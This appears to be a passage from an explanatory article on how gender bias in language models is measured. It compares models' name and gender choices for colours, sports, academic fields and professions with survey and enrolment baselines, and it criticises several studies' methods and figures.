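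Other cues can outweigh colour when people judge which gender a toy is for. In a survey of 530 adults described in *Gender typing of children's sports toys persists*, respondents generally considered pink toys appropriate for girls but linked toys for aggressive sports with boys, even when the toys were pink.

### Favorite colors as a baseline

Surveys of favorite colors usually report what percentage of women and of men choose each color. A tester who gives a model a color and asks for a name instead needs the percentage of women among the people who choose that color. Cohen's survey, in which 749 American parents picked from seven colors in 2010, allows a rough calculation of this percentage. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of women and men.

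| Favorite color | Women | Men | Women among those choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 31.2% | 17.8% | 64% |
| Blue | 25.9% | 42.2% | 38% |
| Green | 15.4% | 20.0% | 44% |
| Red | 11.7% | 7.0% | 63% |
| Yellow | 7.1% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Pink | 6.6% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Orange | 2.1% | 4.9% | 30% |

Very few women chose pink, but almost everyone who chose it was a woman. A model that nearly always gives a person who loves pink a woman's name would be close to this survey. A model that always gives a person who loves blue a man's name would exaggerate a much smaller difference, since 38% of the people who prefer blue would be women. The figure for pink is imprecise because only 37 women and one man chose it.

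Other surveys would give other baselines. Among the Swiss children, 55.7% of girls and 41.2% of boys chose blue as their favourite, so a child who likes blue would be slightly more likely to be a girl, although the difference was not statistically significant. Pink or purple was chosen by 26.2% of the girls and 1.5% of the boys. Almost no Swiss adults of either sex chose pink. A tester who asks about "a person" without giving an age could justify using either the children's or the adults' figures as the baseline.

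The way researchers group colours also affects the results. Jonauskaite and colleagues counted pink and purple together. If Cohen's figures were grouped the same way, women would make up 67% of those who chose either colour, compared with 93% for pink alone, because purple is popular with both sexes.

Most of Cohen's respondents came from the email list of one university in the southeastern United States, and all were parents, which may have affected their answers. Compared with parents of the same sex who had both sons and daughters, fathers with only sons had more than twice the odds of preferring blue, and mothers with only sons had about half the odds. Cohen takes this as a sign that people's surroundings still affect their colour preferences in adulthood, but could not rule out an effect of having fewer children. The survey also left out black, white and brown, so it provides no baseline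 for a prompt about someone who likes one of those colours.

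## Gender stereotypes of academic fields and how they differ from enrolment

Unlike favourite colours, academic fields have official statistics by gender. Governments count how many women and men take degrees in each subject, and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics collects these counts in an annual survey. A tester can therefore use either what people believe about a field or who actually studies it as the baseline. The two are easy to confuse when people treat science, or STEM, as a single field, because engineering and biology have very different proportions of women.

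### Masculine and feminine subjects

Kalhor and Bahrak support their choice of academic fields with *Gender-Stereotypic Perceptions of Academic Disciplines*, a 1989 paper by John Archer and Sara Freedman. Archer and Freedman asked British college students to rate disciplines on several scales, including one from masculine to feminine. The students rated engineering, physics, chemistry and mathematics as masculine, and English, biology, psychology, French and sociology as feminine.

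These ratings are from one country and are almost 40 years old. Enrolment has since changed a lot in at least some fields. Miller, Eagly and Linn (2014), in *Women's Representation in Science Predicts National Gender-Science Stereotypes*, report that American women earned 19% of bachelor's degrees in chemistry in 1966 and 49% by the time they wrote. Beliefs have changed too. Several decades ago, a researcher asked nearly 5,000 American and Canadian children to draw a scientist, and only 28 (less than 1%) drew a woman. In a 2009 study of American children, 35% did.

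People can know which gender is the majority in a field and still misjudge how large that majority is. In a study by Guy Boysen and colleagues, summarized in the British Psychological Society's *People tend to believe that psychology is a “feminine” discipline*, participants estimated that 62% of psychology students are women. In the United States, women earn more than 70% of doctorates in the subject.

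### Automatic associations with science

Few people openly agree that science is for men, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't ask for an opinion. In an Implicit Association Test, words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys. In one round, words for men share a key with sciences such as physics, while words for women share the other key with liberal arts such as history. In the other round, the pairings switch. Someone who sorts faster with the first pairing links science more readily with men. To score the test, researchers divide the difference in average response time between the rounds by how much that person's response times vary, so a score of zero means no association.

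*National differences in gender–science stereotypes predict national sex differences in science* (Nosek, Smyth and colleagues, 2009) reports on more than half a million Implicit Association Tests taken on a public website. In about 70% of them, participants linked science with men more readily than with women. Among the 298,846 tests taken by citizens of 34 countries, each country's average score correlated with boys' lead over girls in an international science exam for 14-year-olds (r = 0.60). The stereotypes participants reported when asked directly correlated less strongly with the exam gap (r = 0.39).

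The correlation for the 2003 science exam remained after the researchers removed an outlying country and added nine other variables, including national income. The correlation for the 1999 mathematics exam disappeared when they removed a single country. Nosek and colleagues think that stereotypes and achievement reinforce each other, which is consistent with the data but cannot be established from them. Some of the national averages are also unreliable. The United States supplied 248,306 of the tests and Moldova 15, and everyone who took part had chosen to visit the website.

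The test also combines fields that a tester of language models would want to separate. Its science words include both biology and engineering, but in the United States women are a majority of biology graduates and a small minority of engineering graduates. Its liberal arts words, which share a key with women in the stereotypical round, include philosophy, a field in which women earn only about a third of American doctorates. A country's score is therefore a baseline for "science" in general, not for any particular discipline.

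Miller, Eagly and Linn used data from the same website, with about 350,000 participants in 66 countries, to see whether these associations follow enrolment. In countries where women were a larger share of science students, people linked science with men less strongly. Women's enrolment accounted for about a fifth of the differences between countries in what people said and a quarter of the differences in their test scores. But the association was still strong in Argentina and Bulgaria, where women were about half of science students and researchers. It was also strong in the Netherlands, despite high overall gender equality, because men dominated science fields there.

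Experience of a particular field seems to affect stated beliefs more than automatic ones. Smyth and Nosek (2015), in *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists*, found that people's stated beliefs about science and gender matched the proportions of women and men in their discipline, while their automatic associations varied with how strongly they identified with science.

### Fields thought to require brilliance

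Stereotypes about science cannot explain why there are so few women in philosophy. Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions across Academic Disciplines* that women are rarer in fields whose members think success requires raw talent. According to this hypothesis, people attribute brilliance to men more often than to women, so women avoid these fields or face doubts about their ability.

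The researchers surveyed 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as one that top scholars in their field need an aptitude that can't be taught. The more strongly a field's members agreed, the smaller women's share of its doctorates was, with a correlation of −0.60. The pattern held within the sciences and within the humanities and social sciences. Women earned more than 70% of doctorates in psychology and art history but less than 35% in philosophy and economics, which also fitted the pattern. Differences in the fields' working hours and selectivity did not explain the result.

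Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, added scores from the Graduate Record Examination, the American graduate admissions test, to the analysis. They found that a field's mathematical content predicted its share of women and that beliefs about innate ability no longer did. Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, replied that the added variables overlapped too much. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of variables that rise and fall together, and this overlap was more than a hundred times the recommended limit. In analyses that avoided the problem, beliefs about brilliance still predicted women's share.

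With only 30 disciplines, no analysis can completely separate the effect of mathematical content from that of a reputation for brilliance. Philosophy supports the brilliance hypothesis because it has few women and uses little mathematics. The survey measured what academics think their own field requires, not whether the public thinks of philosophers as men. It can therefore help researchers choose which fields to test, but it can't serve as a baseline for language models' answers.

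### Who studies what

Women were 35% of the world's STEM graduates in 2018–23, the same as a decade earlier, according to data from the UNESCO Institute for Statistics (Montoya, 2024, *New UIS data show that the share of women in STEM graduates*). An earlier World Bank count, *There are fewer female than male STEM graduates*, found that men outnumbered women in 107 of 114 economies.

The total does not show the large differences between fields. The table compares Montoya's worldwide figures for 2016–18 with American figures from Parhami (2021), in *Women in Science and Engineering*.

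| Field | Women among graduates worldwide | Women among US bachelor's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 28%, including manufacturing and construction | 20%, including technology |
| Computing | 30% | 19% |
| Natural sciences and mathematics | 57% | 60% in biology, 43% in mathematics, 39% in physical sciences |

Medicine needs a separate figure because the broad category of education, health and welfare groups future doctors with nurses, teachers and social workers. Women are over 75% of new students in that category in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), but Parhami puts them at just over half of American medical students. A model that made three-quarters of medical students women would match the broad category but overstate women's share of American medical students.

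Women's share of graduates in a field also varies by country and over time. In UNESCO figures from 2021, reprinted by FinChannel, their share of engineering graduates in eight OECD members ranged from 14.0% in Japan to 26.1% in France. In Saudi Arabia, women earned 70% of degrees in natural sciences, mathematics and statistics in 2019 but 4% of those in engineering, manufacturing and construction, so a single figure for STEM would be wrong for both groups of students. In the United States, women's share of bachelor's degrees in computer science fell from 37% in 1985 to 18% in 2015.

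### Larger gaps in richer countries

Women and men often choose less similar subjects in richer countries with more equal laws and opportunities than in other countries, a pattern that researchers call the gender-equality paradox. In Finland, Germany and Sweden, according to Montoya, the percentage of men who graduate in STEM exceeds the percentage of women by more than 30 points, while Mauritania, Samoa and Tanzania have no gap. Iceland is one exception to the pattern. It regularly leads international rankings of gender equality, and women are more than 40% of its STEM graduates.

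In *Indulging Our Gendered Selves?* (2009), the sociologists Maria Charles and Karen Bradley compare fields of study in 44 countries and argue that rich societies encourage young people to choose a subject that expresses who they are. Most people in these societies also believe that women and men differ by nature, and many students' sense of who they are already fits this belief. Where incomes are low or insecure, students have more reason to choose whatever leads to a good job, and women enter engineering for the same reason as men. Rich countries also offer more courses in fields that attract many women, such as health and education. Equal rights do not remove the difference in what women and men study, because people can regard women as men's equals and still expect them to like different things.

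The psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary (2018) put more weight on individual strengths. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education*, they analysed the school test results of about 472,000 teenagers in 67 countries and regions. In most places, girls did at least as well as boys in science. But a boy's best subject was more often science, and a girl's reading, even when the two had equal science scores. Stoet and Geary suggest that students in secure, wealthy countries are freer to follow their best subject and their interests, while poorer students feel more pressure to choose a well-paid field. They reported a correlation of −0.47 between a country's gender equality and women's representation among its STEM graduates.

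Sarah Richardson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result but could not match the figures for women's representation. Stoet and Geary then published a correction explaining that they had divided the percentage of female graduates who studied STEM by the sum of that percentage and the corresponding one for men, rather than using women's share of STEM graduates.

Women's share of STEM graduates can differ greatly from Stoet and Geary's measure, which compares the percentage of women who studied STEM with the percentage of men who did. Suppose that 700 women and 300 men graduate in a country, and that 20% of the women and 40% of the men studied STEM. Women are then 140 of the 260 STEM graduates, or 54%. Stoet and Geary's measure gives 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 33%. They argue that it shows how women's choices differ from men's even when more women go to university. Richardson and colleagues reply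 that this is not what readers understand by women's representation. When they used the ordinary share, they found a weaker relationship with gender equality, and it depended on which index of equality they used.

Either measure can suit a study of how students choose fields. A test that asks a model to name a STEM student must use the ordinary share, because the tester wants to know how likely a student in that field is to be a woman. In the example, a model that gave women's names 54% of the time would match enrolment, even though women there are half as likely as men to choose STEM.

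Breda, Jouini and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation in *Gender Stereotypes Can Explain the Gender-Equality Paradox*. They used a survey of 15-year-olds in 64 countries to infer the strength of each country's stereotype about mathematics from how differently boys and girls of similar ability answered questions about the subject. The stereotype was stronger in richer and more equal countries, and it largely accounted for the wider gap there between boys' and girls' intentions to study mathematics. Clotilde Napp, one of the researchers, later found that text from richer and more individualistic countries also contained stronger gender associations.

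This result supports Charles and Bradley's emphasis on culture over the explanation that freedom lets people act on preferences they already have. It is not conclusive, because the measure of stereotypes comes from students' own answers. If girls in rich countries were less interested in mathematics for some other reason, their answers might look much the same. All three explanations also depend on comparing a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways.

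### The Iranian figure

Kalhor and Bahrak suggest that models repeat Western stereotypes, relying on their figure that women make up 70% of Iran's engineering and STEM graduates. They cite a 2019 UNESCO item called "Women in STEM in Iran" for this figure, without specifying a table or year of graduation.

Similar figures have circulated for years, but they do not all cover the same students. In 2012, Physics Today's *Iranian restrictions of undergraduate women draw criticism* reported that women earned about 70% of science degrees. In 2015, Physics Today's *Women taking their place in Iran's tech startups* cited a Forbes report that more than 70% of science and technology students were women. Quartz's *Iran and Saudi Arabia lead when it comes to women in science* gave nearly 70% for STEM graduates, and Parhami repeats that version. Quartz also reports that over 60% of Saudi graduates "in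 science" are women, although women there earn almost none of the engineering degrees. Most likely the Iranian figure, too, originally described the natural sciences, and later writers extended it to engineering.

UNESCO data contradict the broader claim. The World Bank puts women's share of Iran's STEM graduates at 28.6% in 2011 and 31.2% in 2017. Our World in Data's *Share of women graduating from STEM programs in tertiary education* (2024) explains that the World Bank takes this indicator from the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, and that it is the number of women graduating in STEM fields divided by the number of all graduates in those fields. It is therefore not Stoet and Geary's measure.

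The 31.2% figure is women's share of graduates across all STEM fields, but it limits how high their share in engineering can be. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Engineering Capability Review*, 30% of all Iranian graduates are in engineering, manufacturing and construction, the highest percentage in its index. If 70% of those graduates were women, they would make up 21% of all Iranian graduates. For women to be only 31.2% of STEM graduates, STEM would then have to account for at least two-thirds of all degrees in Iran, even if no women graduated in physics, biology or computing. The two sources may cover different years, but no plausible change between years would make the 70% figure correct. If women's share is lower in engineering than in the rest of STEM, as it is worldwide, it must be below 31.2%.

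Rankings based on the number of women, rather than their percentage, may have made the higher figure seem credible. Parhami reports that Iran ranked first in the world for women's enrolment in engineering in UNESCO's 2012 data. An online ranking, *Iran - Female Tertiary Education Graduates in Engineering, Manufacturing and Construction*, also puts Iran first, with 75,713 women graduating in 2014 compared with 48,260 in the United States. If women were 30% of Iran's engineering graduates, about 177,000 men would have graduated alongside them.

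In Persian, one of the four models gave every engineering student a man's name. How biased such a model appears depends on which figure its output is compared with.

| Field and figure used | Women among graduates | Verdict on a model that always answers with a man |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, using the claim of 70% | 70% | Wrong about which gender is the majority |
| Engineering, using the World Bank's STEM figure as an upper limit | probably below 31% | Right about the majority, but leaves out a substantial minority |
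| Natural sciences, using the 2012 figure | about 70% | Wrong about which gender is the majority |

For engineering, the model exaggerates a real imbalance instead of reversing it. For physics or chemistry, the same answer might well contradict Iranian enrolment, but checking this would require newer figures for each subject. The 2012 report was a response to Iran's announcement that it would bar women from 77 undergraduate programmes, so the proportions may have changed since. One of Kalhor and Bahrak's prompts is about a student of computer engineering, a subject that statisticians may count under either computing or engineering.

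The baseline changes again if the prompt describes a working engineer. The World Bank's *Gender Landscape Brief* puts Iran's 2023 labour force participation at 14.4% for women and 70.6% for men, and Parhami describes female STEM graduates' struggle to find jobs in their fields.

Iranian participants in one study associated science with men about as strongly as Americans did. The country table in Nosek, Smyth and colleagues' *Supporting Information for National differences in gender-science stereotypes predict national sex differences* lists an average score of 0.36 for the 152 Iranians, compared with 0.38 for Americans and 0.41 across 34 countries. The Iranian sample is small and self-selected, but it gives no sign that Iranians link science with women. A model that assumes an Iranian physics student is a man could therefore be wrong about who studies physics in Iran and still match an association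 that many Iranians hold.

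## Asking a model to name an imagined person

Kalhor and Bahrak wanted to compare Persian with English. Persian uses one pronoun, *u*, for both "he" and "she", so a sentence about a physics student may not reveal whether the student is a woman or a man. A first name usually does, which is why they asked models for names.

Names have advantages over pronouns in English too. In a story with several characters, it can be unclear whom "he" refers to, and a first-person narrator may never be called "he" or "she". Chen and colleagues used names in their study of stories about occupations.

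### The prompts

Kalhor and Bahrak used 96 prompts in Persian and the same 96 in English. The prompts cover 66 academic fields, ten colours, ten sports and ten professions. The researchers reported the results for the academic fields by broad discipline, which can hide large differences between fields. Their health and medical sciences group, for example, includes both nursing and medicine.

Each prompt begins with an instruction to reply with only one suitable name, followed by a sentence about a person whose gender isn't stated. For fields and professions, the person is a friend of the user who is, for instance, studying computer engineering, and the model has to give the friend's name. For colours and sports, the user wants a name for a story character who likes the colour or is interested in the sport. The English sentences repeat "my friend" and "the character" to avoid pronouns that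 would reveal the person's gender.

GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B each answered every prompt 100 times in each language. When a model gave no name, or a name that no human would have, the researchers tried up to two more times. In English, they obtained all 9,600 names from each model. In Persian, between 2 and 193 names per model were still missing, with Qwen missing the most (2%). Gaps this small hardly affect the overall results, but they could matter if most came from a few prompts.

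Single answers can be misleading. The paper's sample answers include Emily for the English-speaking student of computer engineering and James for the teacher. The models would seem to reverse the usual stereotypes if judged by these two answers alone.

### From a name to a gender

Two commercial services, Genderize.io and Namsor, labelled each name as female or male. They disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones. Most of the disputed Persian names were rare, archaic or new. Kalhor and Bahrak settled the Persian disputes by consulting Iran's official name register, which agreed with Genderize.io in 76% of cases and Namsor in 24%. In a manual check of 200 Persian names, Genderize.io labelled 95% correctly and Namsor 86%. Both labelled roughly 98% of English names correctly.

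Checking only the names on which the two services disagreed misses any errors they share. Together, the figures above suggest that both services gave the same wrong label to perhaps 2% to 4% of the Persian names.

Namsor's poor result may be partly because Kalhor and Bahrak removed surnames, which Namsor can use along with first names. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, gave Namsor surnames when they tested both services on 11,999 marathon finishers who had stated their own gender. Namsor failed to label 4.8% of them correctly, compared with 8.0% for Genderize.io.

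Both services did much worse with Asian runners than with European ones. Namsor's error rate was 12.8% in Asia and 0.4% in Europe, while Genderize.io's was 17.3% and 2.4%. Many of the Asian runners were Chinese, so these rates do not apply directly to Iranian names. Genderize.io also mistook women for men more often than men for women, which would lower the female share.

Unisex names can distort the female share even when a service's data are right. Suppose a model answers "Robin" a hundred times, and 55% of people with that name are women. The service labels every answer as female, so the female share is 100%. Chen and colleagues' rule would not help, since they set aside only names with a score between 0.49 and 0.51.

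A tester could instead average the probabilities that the services supply with their labels, which gives a share of 55%. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, warn, based on evidence from inferring voters' race from their names, that this kind of averaging can badly understate differences between groups of real people. The objection is weaker for an invented character, who has no gender beyond what the name suggests.

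Dropping the names that a service cannot label can also bias the results. Pipal and colleagues ran Genderize.io on 10,000 Chinese given names, many of them common among both women and men. When they specified that the names were Chinese, accuracy on the labelled names rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the proportion labelled fell from 79% to 50%. If the missing names belong more often to one gender, the female share among the remaining names will be wrong even if every label is correct.

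The English instruction also made unisex answers less likely. It required the full name rather than a shortened form, which ruled out Alex, Sam and Chris. The Persian instruction had no such rule.

### Female shares in the four domains

The share of women's names was close to zero for football, basketball, wrestling and boxing with every model, and much higher for gymnastics and figure skating. The boxing result is consistent with most people's view that boxing is a male sport. But only a minority of Croatian students called basketball a male sport, and the models could have given women's names for it half the time across a hundred requests.

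Swimming and tennis had higher female shares in English than in Persian. Kalhor and Bahrak point out that both sports are less accessible to women in Iran. Football is harder to compare because the Persian word means soccer, while a model's English answers may refer to American football.

Pink and purple often had female shares near 100% in both languages, and black's was much lower. Judged by Cohen's survey of favourite colours, the models are roughly right about pink but greatly exaggerate the gender difference for purple, which many men also chose.

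In Persian, the models gave far more men's names than women's for most academic disciplines. The female share was lowest in engineering and technology and in business and economics, where Gemini produced no women's names in about 1,700 requests. The share was moderately higher in education. In English, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 in particular gave more women's names.

The professions followed the pattern of earlier studies, with high female shares for nurses and psychologists and almost none for engineers, plumbers and carpenters. The female share for actors was unexpectedly low, and Kalhor and Bahrak suggest that this is because "actor" used to mean a man. That explanation fits English, which also has "actress", better than Persian, whose usual word for an actor has no gender.

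Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian than in English, although their own skew index is higher in English for three of the four models. The shares of female names alone do not show which language has the greater disparities either, because all 96 prompts include a category, such as a sport or colour. Testers need a control prompt in both languages that asks only for a character's name, to show how much of the difference between the languages comes from a model's general tendency to choose names of one gender.

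### Names that echo the prompt

Kalhor and Bahrak suggest that colours drew more women's names in English because some women's names, such as Violet, match colour words. Such matches can also produce men's names, as the sample English answer for green was Oliver, which contains "olive". Persian names for both sexes can also resemble colour words. The woman's name Banafsheh (violet) is almost the same as *banafsh* (purple), and the man's name Siavash resembles *siah* (black). The problem may affect sports too, since the sample answer for figure skating was Elsa, the name of the queen who magically controls ice in Disney's *Frozen*.

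One remedy is to recalculate the female share without the names that echo the prompt. Another is to mention the colour without saying that anyone likes it, for example by asking for the name of a character who lives next door to a purple house. If women's names are just as common in the answers, the word "purple" is enough to produce them and the character's taste has little effect.

### Friends and fictional characters

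The prompts about fields and professions mention a friend, while those about colours and sports mention a fictional character, so a difference between domains may be due to this change in wording. Kalhor and Bahrak mention a friend because people naturally write to models this way. This is a good reason to use the wording, but it does not justify using it in only two of the four domains.

The difference could be large, because models use certain names especially often in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories from simple prompts such as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary English novels. If the characters a model writes about most often are men, the story prompts will lower the female share for every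 sport and colour, regardless of the gender the model associates with each.

The sample prompts also differ between the languages. In Persian, the person who likes green is the story's main character, while in English they are "a character". If a model tends to make main characters men, this difference alone would lower the share of women in the Persian results.

The sport prompts also describe someone who is "interested in" a sport and may only watch it, so counts of the women and men who play the sport are the wrong baseline. A prompt about someone who boxes or figure-skates would be easier to compare with those counts.

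One name can make up a large share of a model's answers to a single prompt. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, analysed 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they gave no special instructions about names, a model's most common name belonged on average to more than a fifth of its named characters. If the same happens in a hundred answers about tennis, labelling that one name with the wrong gender can change the female share by more than 20 percentage points.

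Running one sentence a hundred times measures precisely how a model responds to it, but another wording might change the most common answer. Running ten wordings ten times each would take the same number of runs and show how much the result depends on the wording.

### Separating language from culture

When Kalhor and Bahrak switched from Persian to English, they also switched from Iranian names to English ones. Languages tend to share few names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the 50 most common names in models' English, Spanish, French and German stories, and found that each pair of languages shared only about nine names on average. Persian and English probably share even fewer.

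A low female share in Persian could therefore come from the language of the prompt, from what a model associates with Iranians, or from which Iranian names are most common in its training text. English prompts that ask for an Iranian name and Persian prompts that ask for an English one would help separate these explanations. If the English prompts for Iranian names also produced mostly men, the language of the prompt could not be the main cause.

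*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used a similar design to study advice about personal dilemmas such as arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence stating the user's country. When the country was the same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less individualist advice in the local language than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more individualist advice. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. If the same happens with names, switching to Persian could raise one model's female share and lower another's, so an average across models would be misleading.

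Kalhor and Bahrak also have no measure of what Iranians believe about most of the categories. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), which audits the personality traits that models attribute to women and men, shows why such a measure matters. One model matched the human baseline in English but exaggerated it in Korean. DeepSeek, answering in Chinese, showed almost no gender difference in emotionality (d = 0.11), although the Hong Kong baseline was much larger (d = 0.65). A difference between a model's answers in two languages can therefore reflect a difference between two populations or an error in either language.

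Farsi, Bali and colleagues used questionnaires completed by 250 Persian speakers to develop *PBBQ*, a test of social bias with 16 cultural categories. A similar survey about sports, colours and academic fields would provide the missing baseline.

Gender bias in language models probably differs somewhat between Persian and English even when names aren't involved. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models in Farsi* (Farsi is Persian), Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues tested models on emotion analysis, question answering and the completion of hurtful sentences. They also found patterns of gender bias that differ from those in English.

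### The Edinburgh benchmark in 30 languages

In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), a group based at the University of Edinburgh, compared many more languages without using names. They started with 3,565 English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes, such as that women are neat or that men are leaders. They used Google Translate to translate them into 29 other European languages and discarded translations that scored poorly on an automatic quality check. Persian is not among the languages.

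GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an introduction to the benchmark for general readers, gives the example "I vacuumed the entire house." The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to this sentence followed by "she said" and by "he said". In Polish, the verb for vacuuming already shows the speaker's gender, so the researchers compare its two forms. Finnish and Turkish have no gendered pronouns, so they use "the woman said" and "the man said". The same method would work in Persian, and it doesn't need a service that guesses gender from names.

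Models often prefer masculine forms whatever the sentence means, partly because these forms are more common in their training text. To correct for this, Rowe and colleagues averaged the preference for masculine forms over seven stereotypes about women and seven about men, for each model and language, and measured how far each stereotype departed from that average. A general preference for masculine forms in one language therefore does not count as stronger stereotyping.

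All 24 models tested showed much the same pattern. They linked women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Three of the 16 stereotypes were weak or reversed in most languages: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual.

Stereotyping was generally stronger in the languages that a model officially supports than in those it had learned incidentally. This is evidence against a general rule that models stereotype more in languages with less training text, which Kalhor and Bahrak's result for Persian might suggest. It does not refute their result, because linking neatness with women is a different task from naming a boxer, and none of the 30 languages is spoken mainly in Iran.

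Larger models also showed stronger stereotypes than smaller ones, so newer, more capable models may still make the associations that Kalhor and Bahrak found. Their exact percentages, however, are out of date. Mozo Quesada and colleagues have already used newer models from all four families, including GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and only rerunning the prompts would show how such models answer.

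The similarity between the 30 languages comes partly from the method. Rowe and colleagues translated one list of sentences into every language, and they acknowledge that the stereotypes may reflect English-speaking countries more than others. A belief that exists only in Hungary or Malta could not show up in their results. Kalhor and Bahrak's list of sports includes figure skating but also leaves out a local activity, the exercises of the *zurkhaneh*, the traditional Iranian gymnasium, which have long been practised by men.

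## Other ways to draw out an association

When Kalhor and Bahrak asked four models to name a character interested in basketball, the models gave almost no women's names. In another study, a researcher asked six models who had won Olympic basketball medals, without specifying the men's or the women's event, and the answers leaned only slightly towards the men's results. In English, swimming drew more women's names than basketball did, but the medal answers for swimming leaned strongly towards men. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast, but the two requests also measure different things.

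### Guessing who wrote a sentence

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave three OpenAI models sentences that a young child might have written, spelling mistakes included. The sentences came in 20 pairs, each with a stereotypically feminine and a stereotypically masculine version. In one pair the child's favourite colour is pink or blue, and in another the child has just started gymnastics or hockey. The researchers asked each model to imagine a potential writer and give a name, an age and a gender, using ten separate chats for each sentence. They used this indirect wording because the models would not answer when asked directly whether a girl or a boy had written a sentence.

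With this method, the model's output includes the writer's gender, so nobody has to infer it from a name. Non-binary is also a possible answer.

Fulgu and Capraro scored the answers with what they call an inclusivity index. A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. The stereotypical answer is 1 for a feminine sentence and 0 for a masculine one. The index for a sentence is the average distance between the two:

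I = mean(|stereotypical answer − actual answer|)

Suppose a model is given the sentence "Yesterday I started hocky" ten times and answers with a boy nine times and a girl once. The stereotypical answer, a boy, is coded as 0, so each boy is at a distance of 0 and the girl is at a distance of 1. The index is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, which is GPT-4o's score on this sentence. The index ranges from 0, when every answer fits the stereotype, to 1, when every answer goes against it.

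All three models attributed masculine sentences to girls far more often than they attributed feminine sentences to boys. The average index for masculine and feminine sentences, respectively, was 0.535 and 0.050 with GPT-3.5, 0.312 and 0.043 with GPT-4, and 0.250 and 0.027 with GPT-4o. Every model always identified the child who likes pink as a girl, and mostly identified the child who likes blue as a girl too. Fulgu and Capraro suspected that later stages of training had caused this asymmetry.

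The published statistics overstate how certain the asymmetry is. The standard errors show that Fulgu and Capraro counted all 200 answers on each side as separate observations, although the ten answers to each sentence are not independent tests of a stereotype. Comparing the 20 sentence averages on each side instead lowers the test statistic for GPT-4o from 6.9 to about 2.8, which is still significant.

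Three of the pairs were controls that stated the child's gender, and the models sometimes failed them. When given a sentence by a child who had drawn a self-portrait of a boy, GPT-3.5 imagined a girl in nine out of ten answers. When the researchers asked about these answers, the model correctly identified the boy, and in five of the nine cases it gave diversity as a reason for choosing a girl. A model's explanation of its own answers is weak evidence of what produced them, but a high index may come from a general tendency to vary characters rather than from a weak association between the activity and boys.

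Other details in a sentence can also affect the result. The best-known example is "I love playing fotbal! Im practicing with my cosin Michael", which GPT-3.5 always attributed to a girl. GPT-4o mostly did too, with an average answer of 0.8. But GPT-4o always attributed another sentence, about a child who loves playing football in PE, to a boy. That sentence mentions no cousin, so the name Michael may have mattered more than football.

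Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested this kind of influence directly. They asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for one of two people in a sentence, such as a mechanic who tells a customer that the repair is complete. Four models' choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. The researchers then added a sentence that gave the customer's gender but no information about the mechanic. The correlations weakened or disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. These models tended to repeat the other person's gender, while the GPT models seemed to do the reverse with Michael. This is a reason for testers to leave other people out of their sentences or vary those people's gender.

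### The same test on newer models

The asymmetry in the GPT models is now mainly of historical interest. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated the test with the same sentences on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, this time comparing sentence averages.

If non-binary writers count as half, the female share equals the index for masculine sentences and 1 minus the index for feminine sentences. The fourth column of the table shows the category effect, which is the difference between the two female shares. The last column shows which sentences the model gave to the other gender significantly more often.

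| Model | Index, feminine sentences | Index, masculine sentences | Category effect (percentage points) | Given to the other gender more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 84 | no significant difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 81 | no significant difference |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 77 | no significant difference |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 75 | feminine |
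| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 71 | no significant difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 68 | feminine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 66 | masculine |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 65 | feminine |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 64 | no significant difference |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 45 | masculine |

Two models leaned the same way as the older GPT models, three leaned the other way, and five showed no significant difference.

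A model can show "no difference" and still answer stereotypically. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 score about 0.1 on both kinds of sentence, so roughly nine in ten of their answers are stereotypical. A model that chose girls and boys equally often, regardless of stereotype, would score 0.5 on both and also show no difference. The difference between the two indices reflects a model's overall lean, not the category effect. The three models with the largest category effects all show no difference, while Mistral Small 4, which has a clear asymmetry, has the smallest.

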